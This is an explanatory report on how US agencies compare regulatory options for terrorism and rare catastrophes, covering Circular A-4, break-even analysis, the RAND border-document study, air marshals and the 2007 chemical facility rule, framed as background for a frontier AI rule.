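# How US agencies compared regulatory options against terrorism and rare catastrophe, and what that implies for a frontier AI rule

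## What must a US agency do when it compares regulatory options?

Congress writes statutes, and federal agencies fill in the details by issuing rules, which bind companies and individuals much as statutes do. Before issuing a major rule, an agency must normally estimate the rule's costs and benefits and compare it with other ways of dealing with the same problem, including doing nothing. The agency records this work in a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), which some agencies call a regulatory assessment. Presidents have required some form of this analysis since 1981, and the current order dates from 1993.

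The method developed around hazards whose harms are regularly recorded. An agency that regulates car brakes can count crashes, and one that regulates factory smoke can look at hospital admissions. Agencies have little such data on terrorism or on disasters that have happened once or never, but they have still had to compare options for securing chemical plants, airports, pathogen laboratories and nuclear reactors. The drafters of a federal rule on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would be in much the same position, because a large part of the rule's benefit would be preventing catastrophes that have not happened.

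### The order and the office behind it

Under the White House's *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed on September 30, 1993, agencies should weigh the available options, "including the alternative of not regulating", and choose the approach that maximizes net benefits (benefits minus costs), unless a statute requires something else. President Reagan's 1981 order had required benefits to outweigh costs. Clinton asked for a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, and told agencies to consider important effects even if they cannot be quantified. An agency can therefore issue a rule whose quantified benefits fall short of its costs, as security agencies have often needed to do, if it can explain why the unquantified benefits make up the difference.

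Agencies have the heaviest duties for rules that are likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm a sector, jobs or public safety. For these rules, the agency must also analyze the feasible alternatives that it or the public has identified and explain why it prefers its own choice. A rule that only raises "novel legal or policy issues" is also reviewed, but needs a lighter assessment. The order does not cover rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function, except those on procurement and on trade in non-defense goods. Independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were also exempt from review until President Trump included them in February 2025. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) describes this change as a reform with long bipartisan support.

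The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews agencies' significant draft rules and the analyses behind them. Agencies send OIRA a list of planned rules and mark the significant ones, and OIRA has ten working days to add any significant rules it thinks they missed. The agency then submits the draft rule with its analysis, normally once before proposing the rule and again before making it final. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments, questions the numbers, and usually has 90 days to finish. It can clear the rule, often after changes, or return it for more work. These reviews are routine. For example, on August 20, 2026, OIRA received a Department of Homeland Security proposal on fees for foreign students' work permits, which OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists as economically significant.

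John Graham, who ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006, and Paul Noe, his counselor there, argue that an agency devoted to one mission is prone to tunnel vision, and that OIRA can correct for it because it reads analyses from the whole government. The worry fits security agencies well, since officials whose job is to stop the next attack have little reason of their own to ask whether one more guard is worth the money. Courts are a separate check. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, but a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the agency's analysis is part of the record the judge reviews.

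### Circular A-4, and which version applies

The order doesn't specify how to do the arithmetic, so OMB gives those instructions in Circular A-4. OMB published draft guidelines for comment in February 2003, in its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2003). In the same notice, less than eighteen months after the September 11 attacks, it asked the public how agencies should analyze emerging risks and homeland security rules. The final version is dated September 17, 2003. Agencies used it when they wrote the chemical plant rule of 2007 and the airport body scanner rule of 2016.

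Twenty years later President Biden ordered an update, and on November 9, 2023 OMB replaced the 2003 text with a much longer *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The new version applied to proposed and interim final rules from March 1, 2024 and to other final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). (An interim final rule takes effect without first being proposed, and the public comments afterwards.) The revision recommended taking a global view when setting an analysis's scope and allowed agencies to give extra weight to gains and losses for poorer people, according to the journal article *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. It also lowered the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits, to 2 percent. In 2003 OMB had asked for results at both 3 and 7 percent.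 The difference is large for distant disasters. Avoiding a $1 billion loss fifty years from now is worth about $372 million today at 2 percent, $228 million at 3 percent and $34 million at 7 percent.

The White House withdrew the 2023 circular in two steps, so sources disagree on whether it ended in January or February 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), on January 31, and the Federal Register published it on February 6. In section 6(b), he instructed the OMB director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The director did so in memorandum M-25-15, which OMB dates to February 12, 2025. By then the 2023 circular had applied to proposed rules for less than a year and to ordinary final rules for six weeks. Trump also revoked Biden's Executive Order 14094, which started the update, according to the Economic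 Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. That order had raised the $100 million threshold to $200 million, so revoking it restored the lower figure.

The 2003 text of Circular A-4 still appears to govern. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, shows none on the circular after M-25-15, and a March 2026 notice on discount rates concerns Circular A-94. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) excerpts a November 2026 essay in which Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue for exempting tax and transfer rules from OIRA's cost-benefit mandate, which they treat as still in force. The 2003 text may not be permanent. Joseph Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers for the 2023 draft, defends updating it, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in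 Scholarship* (2026), and Graham and Noe expect some of the Biden-era changes to return in modified form.

### What goes into an analysis

The 2003 text has three basic elements: a statement of why a rule is needed, an examination of alternatives, and an evaluation of the benefits and costs of the proposed rule and its main rivals. The need is usually a market failure, meaning that private parties will not solve the problem by themselves. In security, the market failure is usually an externality. For example, the owner of a chemical plant stands to lose only the plant in an attack that could also kill the neighbors, so the owner will tend to buy less protection than the neighbors would want.

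The agency next sets a baseline, its account of what would happen without the rule. OMB described it in 2003 as "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". The baseline is a forecast, so it can differ a good deal from present conditions. If plants are already hiring guards because insurers insist on it, those guards belong in the baseline, and the agency cannot count their costs or benefits as effects of the rule. The choice of baseline can by itself determine the result. An agency that adopts a practice first and analyzes it years later can make the rule look almost free by including the practice in the baseline. When more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice matters, OMB advises agencies to consider measuring the rule against each.

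Costs include what companies spend to comply, what the government spends to enforce, the time people lose, and burdens without a market price, such as a loss of privacy. Benefits are mostly harm avoided. To value preventing deaths in dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. If an agency cannot put a dollar value on an effect, it should count the effect in physical units, or describe it if it cannot be counted.

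### Choosing the options

Under the 2003 text, an agency should develop alternatives to a rule by varying it along several dimensions. The most obvious is stringency, or how much protection the rule requires. The agency can also set different requirements for large and small firms or for different regions. It can vary compliance dates, since a company with a year to plan may meet the same requirement far more cheaply than one with a month, though delay gives up benefits in the meantime. It can enforce the rule through inspections, periodic reports or penalties, and random checks may work nearly as well as constant monitoring at lower cost.

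Some alternatives change the form of the rule. A design standard prescribes the means, such as an eight-foot fence. A performance standard sets a result, such as delaying an intruder long enough for the police to arrive, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. OMB considers performance standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards" because companies can look for the cheapest way to meet them. But someone must be able to measure the result, which is easier for smoke emissions than for resistance to an attack that never happens. An agency should also consider market tools, such as fees or tradable permits, and information measures, such as mandatory disclosure or a public rating system. Information measures may be enough where the problem is that buyers or neighbors do not know the risk.

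The number of options to analyze is a matter of judgment. When options vary along a scale such as stringency, the agency should generally analyze at least three: the one it prefers, a stricter one and a looser one. When a rule bundles several distinct provisions, the agency should analyze them separately, so that the benefits of a good provision don't hide a bad one. The weakness is that the agency chooses the alternatives. It can analyze three options and still learn nothing if one alternative is plainly too weak and the other is far too expensive. OIRA and the commenters have to catch this, and commenters can do so only if they know what else was feasible.

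OMB wants agencies to compare each option not only with doing nothing but also with the next stricter option, to show the added cost and added benefit of moving from one to the other. An invented example shows why. Suppose an agency wants to protect storage sites for a toxic chemical and believes there is a 4 percent chance each year of a successful attack, which would do $5 billion of damage, deaths included. The baseline expected loss is 4 percent of $5 billion, or $200 million a year. A Light option (gates and cameras) would cut that loss by 25 percent. A Medium option, which adds guards and background checks, would cut it by 55 percent. A Strict option, which also limits how much of the chemical each site may hold, would cut it by 65 percent.

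| Option ($ million a year) | Cost | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit | Added cost of this step | Added benefit of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Medium | 40 | 110 | 2.8 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Strict | 95 | 130 | 1.4 | 35 | 55 | 20 |

Light has by far the highest benefit-cost ratio, because cheap first steps buy the most protection per dollar. But Medium is the best choice because it has the highest net benefit, adding $60 million in benefits over Light for another $30 million in costs. OMB warned in both versions of the circular that the ratio "is not a meaningful indicator of net benefits". Strict's benefits also exceed its costs, so an agency that compared it only with doing nothing could present it as a success. Only the last two columns show that its final $55 million in costs buys $20 million of safety.

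### Why rare attacks strain the method

Every benefit in that table depends on the assumed 4 percent annual chance of an attack. If the true chance is 1 percent, benefits fall to a quarter, Medium loses $12.5 million a year, and only Light is worth adopting. At 20 percent, Strict is best, with a net benefit of $555 million against $510 million for Medium. If each year is independent, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about 44 percent at a 4 percent annual risk, about 82 percent at 1 percent, and roughly one in ninety at 20 percent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore count heavily against the 20 percent figure, but would not settle the choice between Light and Medium, which may be the decision the agency faces.

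Unlike corrosion in a pipe, attackers also respond to the rule. A terrorist who finds one site guarded may pick a different target. If half the attacks that the rule stopped at storage sites happened somewhere else with equal damage, every benefit in the table would halve, and Light and Medium would tie at a net $15 million. On the other hand, visible security may persuade some attackers to give up altogether. Data from before the rule describe attackers who had not yet seen it, and a long period without attacks may mean either that existing defenses work or that nobody has tried.

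The example's single damage figure of $5 billion hides the tail, the small number of outcomes far worse than the rest. Suppose that 99 successful attacks in 100 do $1 billion of damage and the hundredth does $400 billion. The average is still almost exactly $5 billion, but four-fifths of it now comes from one kind of event, which would occur about once in 2,500 years if the attack rate is 4 percent a year. Leaving that event out as too speculative removes most of the benefit, and doubling its probability nearly doubles the benefit. OMB requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, but for events of this kind the probabilities used in that analysis have to come largely from expert judgment. Expected-loss calculations also count a thousand deaths in one afternoon the same as a thousand separate deaths, and it is far from clear that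 the public does.

Finally, some of the best evidence is secret. Agencies should ordinarily give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposal, and OMB wants an analysis clear enough that a qualified outsider could follow how the agency reached its estimates. But an agency's reasons for thinking an attack likely may come from intelligence it cannot publish, and a frank account of the weaknesses the Light option would leave open would help an attacker. The agency therefore publishes less, which leaves outside economists less to check. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their weak points, which they know better than the government does. Agencies that could neither estimate the chance of an attack nor publish their grounds for a guess mostly gave no probability and used break-even analysis, which calculates how many attacks, or how much risk, a rule would have to prevent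 for its benefits to equal its costs.

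## How does break-even analysis handle attacks nobody can predict?

Break-even analysis lets an agency calculate how many attacks a rule must stop to justify its cost before anyone forecasts attacks. Officials then judge whether that many are likely. Circular A-4 allowed this in 2003 for benefits that agencies could not measure. Break-even analysis then became the usual method for security rules, partly because the White House did not insist that agencies do more.

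### A "soft" test

OMB's *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003), a report to Congress, lists 69 rules on homeland security and recovery from the September 11 attacks. Agencies meant 49 of them to make another attack less likely, but often did not quantify that benefit. For example, the Department of Transportation expected a rule on hazardous-materials licenses for truck drivers to cost $485 million over ten years, but did not quantify the rule's benefits.

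Of the 22 public comments on the subject, most favored cost-benefit analysis for security rules and two opposed it. OMB agreed with the majority and said agencies should use the same general framework as for other rules, though in an emergency they need do only as much analysis as time allows. It wanted them to count lost time and privacy as costs even when a search is lawful, as at an airport metal detector. OMB had less to offer on benefits, writing that a valid prediction of the next attack "would be as useful as it is elusive".

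In practice, OIRA asked for less than the framework required. By January 2006 the White House had let most security rules take effect without challenging their methods, according to CQ's *Graham Leaves OIRA With a Full Job Jar* (2006). Administration officials said speed mattered more. Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA under Clinton, complained that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had issued "any number of regs" without cost-benefit analysis. She said officials "wink and blink" when they want a security rule out quickly but hold health and safety rules to the full standard.

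Graham, who was about to leave OIRA, told CQ that the science of projecting terrorist risk was only beginning. He told a gathering of former OIRA heads that homeland security rules would face "a more practical and 'soft' test" than standard cost-benefit analysis. *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy*, a critical commentary, reports the latter remark second-hand, citing a trade newsletter. Graham does not name break-even analysis in either account, but it fits his description because it uses a cost and a damage figure without requiring the agency to forecast how likely an attack is.

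Major rules had this difficulty too. Of the eight that lacked full estimates in OMB's (2006) draft report, two were security rules with benefits "very difficult to quantify and monetize". Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government's *Homeland Security*, the notice for a Harvard talk by the consultant Jennifer Baxter, lists three obstacles. Analysts have to work around classified evidence, they struggle to measure how much a security measure reduces risk, and they have no market data on what people would pay for that reduction. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) describes break-even analysis as the Department of Homeland Security's current method. It also found that security rules had mostly not received the analysis that agencies routinely do for transport, safety and environmental rules.

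### The formula and what it assumes

Let *n* be the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the rule, *L* the loss from each, *r* the fraction of them that the rule prevents, and *C* the rule's yearly cost. The rule then prevents *r* × *n* attacks a year, and

net benefit = *r* × *n* × *L* − *C*.

The rule breaks even when *r* × *n* = *C*/*L*, so *C*/*L* is the number of attacks it must prevent each year to break even. Dividing by *r* gives *n* = *C*/(*rL*), the number of attacks that would have to occur each year without the rule. A value below one is easier to read as a frequency. For example, 0.01 attacks a year is one a century.

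In the earlier storage-site example, the Medium option cost $40 million a year, a successful attack did $5 billion of damage, and Medium cut the expected loss by 55 percent. To break even, Medium must prevent 0.008 successful attacks a year, or one every 125 years. Because it stops only 55 percent of them, attackers would have to succeed once every 69 years without it. If only half of all attempts would succeed without it, there must be an attempt about every 34 years. All three figures describe the same option and the same threat, so readers can easily misread one if the agency doesn't say which it is.

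Farrow and Shapiro object that the department's version leaves key assumptions implicit. The choice of *L* can be one of them. Tom LaTourrette and Henry Willis of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, illustrated the problem in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) with a rule costing $425 million a year and 740 scenarios for a nuclear detonation in the United States. The scenarios' losses ranged from $2 billion to $625 billion and averaged $42 billion. At the average loss, the rule breaks even if it prevents one detonation a century. At the highest loss, preventing one in about 1,400 years is enough, and at the lowest, it would have to prevent one every five years. An agency that may pick its own scenario can make almost any rule look worthwhile, and anyone drafting a break-even example for frontier AI would have the same freedom.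 LaTourrette and Willis conclude that a scenario figure is useful only alongside some view of the scenario's probability.

An agency can also leave out *r*. *C*/*L* is the number of attacks a rule must prevent to break even. It equals the number of attacks expected without the rule only if the rule stops every attack. If the rule stops one attack in ten, attacks must be ten times as frequent as *C*/*L* for it to break even.

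Like any expected-loss calculation, the break-even formula gives no extra weight to losses that come all at once. Governments normally reason this way because they can absorb losses that would ruin a person or a firm, but this reasoning becomes doubtful for losses from which a country might not recover. LaTourrette and Willis say that when the harm is catastrophic or irreversible, a measure that caps the worst outcome may be justified even if its expected benefit is less than its cost.

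Finally, the simple version counts preventing attacks as the only benefit and assumes that a prevented attack does not happen somewhere else. Document checks at a border may also catch smugglers, and leaving out that benefit raises the number of attacks the rule must prevent to break even. Ignoring attacks that move elsewhere lowers that number.

### RAND's study of border documents

An analyst who knew the yearly loss from terrorism could instead solve for *r*, the effectiveness the rule needs to break even. LaTourrette and Willis did this for the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative at land borders. In 2004 Congress had told DHS to find a reliable way to check the identity and citizenship of people entering the country, and Customs and Border Protection proposed that US citizens arriving by land from Canada or Mexico show a passport book, a new passport card or a trusted-traveler card.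 Baxter's firm, Industrial Economics, had estimated the costs under contract to the agency and paid RAND to work on the benefits.

The cost estimate was fairly conventional, covering what travelers would pay for documents, the value of trips they would give up, and the government's spending on card readers and extra inspections. The agency's preferred version, which exempted children under 16, would cost $360 million a year if border traffic held steady. Estimates for other versions and traffic forecasts ranged from about $270 million to $520 million.

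LaTourrette and Willis estimated losses from terrorism with a model that Risk Management Solutions, a catastrophe-modeling company, had built for insurers. It covers 37 modes of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to smallpox, on more than 3,000 targets. Twice a year the company convenes experts to judge how likely an attack of any kind is, and then how likely each city, type of target and weapon would be. The model combines those judgments with physical simulations of the damage. In its standard estimate, terrorism in the United States causes an average of 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion in property damage and business interruption a year.

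Converting this to dollars required a value for deaths and injuries, and the choice mattered. With $3 million per death and a modest sum per injury, the annual loss was $2.7 billion. At $6 million per death it was $4.1 billion, and with a higher valuation of injuries as well, $5.2 billion. The required effectiveness is the rule's cost divided by the annual loss, so it ran from 13 percent ($360 million over $2.7 billion) down to 7 percent. LaTourrette and Willis then halved and doubled the threat:

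| Reduction in US terrorism risk needed to cover $360 million a year | Threat halved | Standard threat | Threat doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million per death, modest value for injuries | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| $6 million per death, high value for injuries | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The top row is a lower bound on the harm because it assigns no value to pain or to life itself. Among the other rows, the required reduction still varies more than sevenfold, and the halving and doubling were illustrations, not measured limits on the threat. If the true annual loss had been $500 million, the rule would have needed to prevent about 70 percent of it. If the loss had been below $360 million, even preventing all of it would not have covered the rule's cost.

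The loss estimate comes from an insurers' model that leaves out government buildings and employees, injured shoppers and hotel guests, and the wider economic slump after an attack. LaTourrette and Willis thought the model probably understated the loss. They also thought people might pay more to avoid dying in a terrorist attack than in the workplace and car accidents on which the dollar values were based. The $360 million cost estimate omits any fall in trade with Canada and Mexico.

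To break even, the document check at land crossings would have to remove 7 to 13 percent of all terrorism risk in the country, which includes attacks by people who arrive by air or already live there. Nobody estimated how much it would remove. LaTourrette and Willis wrote that a break-even analysis gives "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve". They suggested that the department estimate the actual effect by evaluating programs after the fact, by modeling, and by asking experts where neither was possible. Their study still improved on using a single scenario, because a skeptic could change the experts' threat estimate or the value of a life and see at once how far the answer moved.

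### Why a break-even figure does not rank the options

Break-even analysis is weakest at comparing alternatives, which the executive order requires agencies to do. Industrial Economics also estimated the cost of a stricter-looking option, under which travelers could use only the passport book. On the same assumptions, it cost $320 million a year, $40 million less than the three-document option the agency chose. With an annual loss of $2.7 billion, the passport-only option breaks even at an 11.9 percent reduction in risk and the three-document option at 13.3 percent. These percentages show only that the passport-only option costs less, because each is a cost divided by the same loss. Ranking options by the reduction they need to break even always favors the cheapest, so doing nothing would rank first, with a required reduction of zero.

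To choose between the options, the agency needs to know how much risk each one removes. The risk reductions in this table are invented, but the costs and the $2.7 billion figure come from the study.

| | Passport book only | Three accepted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ($ million a year) | 320 | 360 |
| Break-even reduction in risk | 11.9% | 13.3% |
| Case 1: reduction, and net benefit ($ million) | 13%, 31 | 14%, 18 |
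| Case 2: reduction, and net benefit ($ million) | 13%, 31 | 16%, 72 |

Both options pass the same break-even thresholds in both cases, but passport-only is the better choice in the first case and the three-document option is better in the second.

An incremental break-even fixes part of this. The agency divides the extra cost by the loss, here $40 million by $2.7 billion, and gets 1.5 percent. The three-document option is better than passport-only if it removes at least 1.5 percentage points more of the risk. Somebody must still judge whether it does, but that judgment concerns only the difference between two ways of checking documents, which border officers may know something about. If the agency has estimates of effectiveness, it can express the same test as an attack rate by dividing the extra cost by the product of the extra reduction and the loss. In the storage-site example, Medium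 covers its cost at an attack rate of 1.5 percent a year but beats Light only above 2 percent. Between those rates, an agency that looked only at Medium's own break-even figure would approve Medium even though Light is better.

The difference between two security levels may be easier to value than either level on its own. Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) studied improved methods for scheduling airport patrols and assigning air marshals to international flights. It estimated large net benefits in both cases and concluded that analysts can value relative gains in security even when the absolute level is unknown. The result depends on an assumption of rationality, presumably that the agency's existing spending already reflected what security was worth, so the inference fails where an agency overspends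 from fear.

### The air marshals

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller 2013) applies break-even analysis to an existing program, the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights mainly to prevent another September 11. The paper estimates the service's cost at $1.2 billion a year, made up of a $950 million budget and about $250 million for the seats that airlines must give up. It compares the service with two cheaper measures. One is a light secondary barrier that blocks the aisle whenever the cockpit door is open in flight. The other is the Federal Flight Deck Officer program, which trains and arms volunteer pilots.

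Stewart and Mueller modeled a hijacking plot as something that must get past every layer of security. Each of eleven checks before boarding has a 10 percent chance of stopping it, the passengers 5 percent, the crew 10 percent, any other police officer on board 1 percent, and the locked cockpit door 75 percent. Multiplying the chances of getting past each layer gives the plot a 6.6 percent chance of success. They chose low figures for these layers so that the three measures under test would have more risk left to reduce. They assumed that air marshals would be on one in ten threatened flights, though press reports put coverage below 5 percent of all flights, and that marshals would almost certainly stop the hijacking when present. They set the loss from a successful attack at $50 billion, which is between the loss from an attack like the one on the Pentagon (about $10 billion with the wider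 disruption) and half the total cost of September 11 (about $100 billion).

| Measure | Cost ($ million a year) | Drop in a plot's chance of success (percentage points) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary cockpit barriers | 13.5 | 5 | 1 in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | 22 | 2 | 1 in 50 years |
| Air marshals | 1,200 | 1 | 2.4 a year |
| Barriers, twice the armed pilots, a quarter of the marshals | 357.5 | 6 | 1 in 8 years |

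Even if the marshals' effect and the loss from an attack were both doubled, the service would break even only with more than one attack every two years. Stewart and Mueller said that such rates "are scarcely being observed" and that the service fails the test. They had used the same reasoning to question airport body scanners, for which the Transportation Security Administration published its own break-even figures.

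Stewart and Mueller describe the 2.4 as a rate of "otherwise successful" attacks, but they calculated the one-point drop over all plots, including the 93 percent that other layers would stop, so it is better understood as a count of plots. Marshals on one threatened flight in ten would stop one in ten of the hijackings that would have got past every other layer, and by that count the service breaks even at 0.24 such hijackings a year, about one every four years. At that rate, there would have been a little under a one-in-ten chance of seeing none in the roughly eleven years between September 11 and the study. The lack of such hijackings is still evidence against the marshals, but "more than two attacks a year" makes the case for them sound weaker than it is.

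Stewart and Mueller's incremental comparison is more damaging. If the government already had the package in the table's last row, restoring the other $900 million of marshals would cut a plot's chance of success by a further 0.1 of a percentage point. At $50 billion per attack, that pays only if there are 18 plots a year. Part of their own proposal also does badly on this test. In their model, the $300 million of marshals that the package keeps adds about 0.02 of a point and would need nearly 30 plots a year. The whole package breaks even at one plot in eight years because it includes barriers and armed pilots, which together would break even at about one plot in 50 years. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that marshals are more flexible than a barrier because the service can move them quickly to meet a specific threat. That flexibility counts for little in the model.

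### Displacement, deterrence and the official's judgment

Several commenters warned OMB in 2003 about displacement, which OMB called the "deflection of risk". The break-even formula can account for this. If a fraction *d* of the attacks a rule prevents go ahead somewhere else and do damage *M*, the rule saves *L* − *dM* per prevented attack instead of *L*, and the break-even rate rises. If all of them move to equally valuable targets, the rule saves nothing, so it cannot break even.

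Displacement is often partial, however. In 1996 a suicide bomber approaching a Tel Aviv shopping mall saw more guards than usual at the entrance and blew himself up at a street intersection instead. Ellig, Guiora and McKenzie (2006), in *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations*, count this as a success despite the harm done, since the damage would have been worse inside. Here *d* was one but *M* was smaller than *L*, so the guards still saved lives. One commenter told OMB that visa and passport controls avoid displacement, since a terrorist kept out of the country cannot switch to another target inside it. That favors the border rule, unless the terrorist crosses between the official entry points.

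RAND's approach accounts for displacement in principle, because an attack that moves to another American city still counts in the national total. In practice, *r* has to capture the effect of displacement, and LaTourrette and Willis did not estimate it. Stewart and Mueller think analysts overrate terrorists' ability to adapt. They cite research in Britain and Spain that found militants poor at planning and slow to learn, and suggest that many, perhaps most, choose targets in ways that look nearly random to outsiders. If they are right, displacement requires a smaller correction for most plots, though the rare competent group may account for most of the expected damage.

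Defenders of security spending respond to the implausible attack rates by arguing that deterrence explains the quiet years. This is a sound point, and Stewart and Mueller account for it by defining risk reduction to include attacks that a measure deters as well as those it foils. But deterrence would have to be large to justify the cost of air marshals. When they assumed that marshals would stop or deter a quarter of the hijackings left over by the other layers, instead of a tenth, risk still fell by only 1.7 percentage points, so marshals would need to face 1.4 plots a year to break even. Terrorists can also read that most flights carry no marshal, which weakens deterrence. Stewart and Mueller suggest that passengers who expect a marshal aboard may also hesitate to fight back.

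Counting indirect losses is a better reply in some cases. OMB accepted them as legitimate costs of terrorism in 2003, citing a study that found separatist violence had hurt the Basque region's economy. They can be much larger than the direct damage. Stewart and Mueller estimate that September 11 cost about $50 billion in deaths, destruction and clean-up, and another $50 billion to $150 billion in lost output. Including such losses would make it easier for the border rule to break even, since RAND's model omits them. It would make little difference for the air marshals, because the $50 billion loss assumed per hijacking already includes them. Even at $200 billion per hijacking, the service would break even only if there were at least 0.6 plots a year.

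The remaining defense is that judging the threat is the official's job. Stewart and Mueller agree that deciding whether the break-even rate is believable is the decision-maker's "prerogative", exercised on expert advice. Ellig and colleagues go further, arguing that two officials with the same analysis can reasonably disagree because they value the outcomes differently. Neither argument excuses the official from naming a number. Someone who approves a program that needs 2.4 plots a year to break even has in effect forecast at least that many, and the break-even figure lets Congress and the public check the forecast against events. If the grounds for the forecast are classified, they can check it only afterwards.

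## What options did the chemical facility rule weigh?

In April 2007 DHS ordered the country's riskiest chemical sites to protect themselves against terrorists, which it estimated would cost $8.5 billion over ten years. It published neither a forecast of attacks nor a break-even figure alongside the rule, and its published summary of the analysis did not compare the rule with any alternative. Congress had already made most of the choices that such a comparison would have covered.

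### From questionnaire to security plan

DHS published the draft rule *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2006) for comment in December 2006 and the interim final rule *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) on April 9, 2007. The rule could cover any site that held dangerous chemicals, whether the owner made, sold or only stored them.

A site with enough of a listed chemical first filled in an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen, with questions such as how many people a worst-case toxic release could expose. DHS combined the answers with other information, including intelligence, to decide whether the site was high risk. Most sites were not, and DHS provisionally placed each of the others in one of four tiers, with the most dangerous in Tier 1.

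High-risk sites then wrote a security vulnerability assessment. Staff listed possible targets, estimated the damage a successful attack on each would do, and judged how likely success was with the existing fences, cameras and guards. DHS used the results to confirm the site's tier. Finally, the owner wrote a site security plan explaining how the site would address its weak points and meet DHS's performance standards. The standards included controlling who entered, keeping vehicles away from critical equipment, preventing theft, sabotage and hacking, checking employees' backgrounds, and rehearsing for emergencies. To stop a truck bomb, one plant might dig a ditch and another install concrete barriers. DHS reviewed the plan and inspected the site. If an owner disobeyed an order, DHS could fine the owner or shut the site down.

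Sites in higher tiers had to meet tougher versions of the same standards. DHS considered the differences between tiers sensitive and planned to treat its guidance on them as protected information. An outside economist therefore could not tell from the standards how much more protection a Tier 1 site needed than a Tier 4 site.

### What Congress settled first

Bills on chemical plant security stalled for five years after the September 11 attacks. According to an article from the Federal Bar Association (2008), Congress and DHS made a deal as the 2006 elections approached because members feared criticism for having done nothing. The deal became Section 550 of the department's annual appropriations act, a page and a half of text that became law on October 4, 2006. A month earlier, the DHS Secretary had asked Congress for authority to set "risk-based performance standards", and Section 550 uses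 the same phrase. So DHS had chosen the form of the rule before it published any analysis of the alternatives.

DHS later reprinted the text as the *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*. Set against the questions that an analysis of options normally covers, it left DHS little to compare:

| Question | Settled by Section 550 | Left to DHS |
|---|---|---|
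| Whether to regulate | Yes, by interim final rule within six months | Nothing |
| Form of the rule | Performance standards, with assessments and plans | The wording of the standards |
| Which sites | Those with "high levels of security risk"; several kinds exempt | Where to draw the line |
| How strict | Stricter where risk is higher | The number of tiers and the demands on each |
| Particular security measures | The site chooses | Nothing |
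| Enforcement | Audits, inspections, fines, closure orders | How often to inspect |
| Duration | Three years | Nothing |

The exemptions covered drinking-water systems, sewage treatment works, sites under the Coast Guard's port security rules, military and Energy Department sites, and anything regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some of these sites hold the same chemicals as the plants DHS could regulate. The clearest example is drinking-water systems that disinfect with chlorine.

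Six months was very little time to write the rule. DHS pointed out that Congress had allowed two years for the first list of chemicals alone, and three years for the rule, under a similar law on chemical accidents. DHS did not have to propose the rule first, because Congress had asked for an interim final rule, but it still took comments for about six weeks and received 106.

The deadline also removed a second requirement that normally makes the government consider alternatives. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to look for less burdensome options when a rule will weigh heavily on small businesses. In its letter on the *Proposed Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Rule* (2007), the SBA Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the government that represents small firms, accepted that DHS might not have time for this analysis before issuing the rule, but saw "no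 reason not to prepare and publish one immediately after". DHS replied that the act applies only where an agency must publish a proposal, which it did not have to do here. It did estimate that small entities owned between 36 and 41 percent of 350 plants sampled from an Environmental Protection Agency database, and concluded that the rule might hurt a substantial number of them. It did not publish a cheaper version for them, arguing that performance standards already let each firm find its own cheapest way to comply.

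### Why the rule could not require safer chemicals

Besides guarding a tank of toxic gas, a plant can reduce the hazard itself by using a less dangerous chemical or process, or by keeping less of the dangerous one on site. Engineers call this inherently safer technology. The Strict option in the earlier storage-site example, which limited how much of the chemical each site could hold, took this approach. Inherently safer technology was probably the most important alternative to the rule DHS wrote.

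Unions, advocacy groups, academics, state agencies and some members of Congress pressed for safer technologies in their comments. Fences and guards make a successful attack less likely, while a safer process reduces the harm from a successful attack or an accident. Supporters added that a plant with less to protect could spend less on security. Many of them wanted the rule to require each plant to analyze safer technologies and report on them in its security plan, a milder step than mandating their use.

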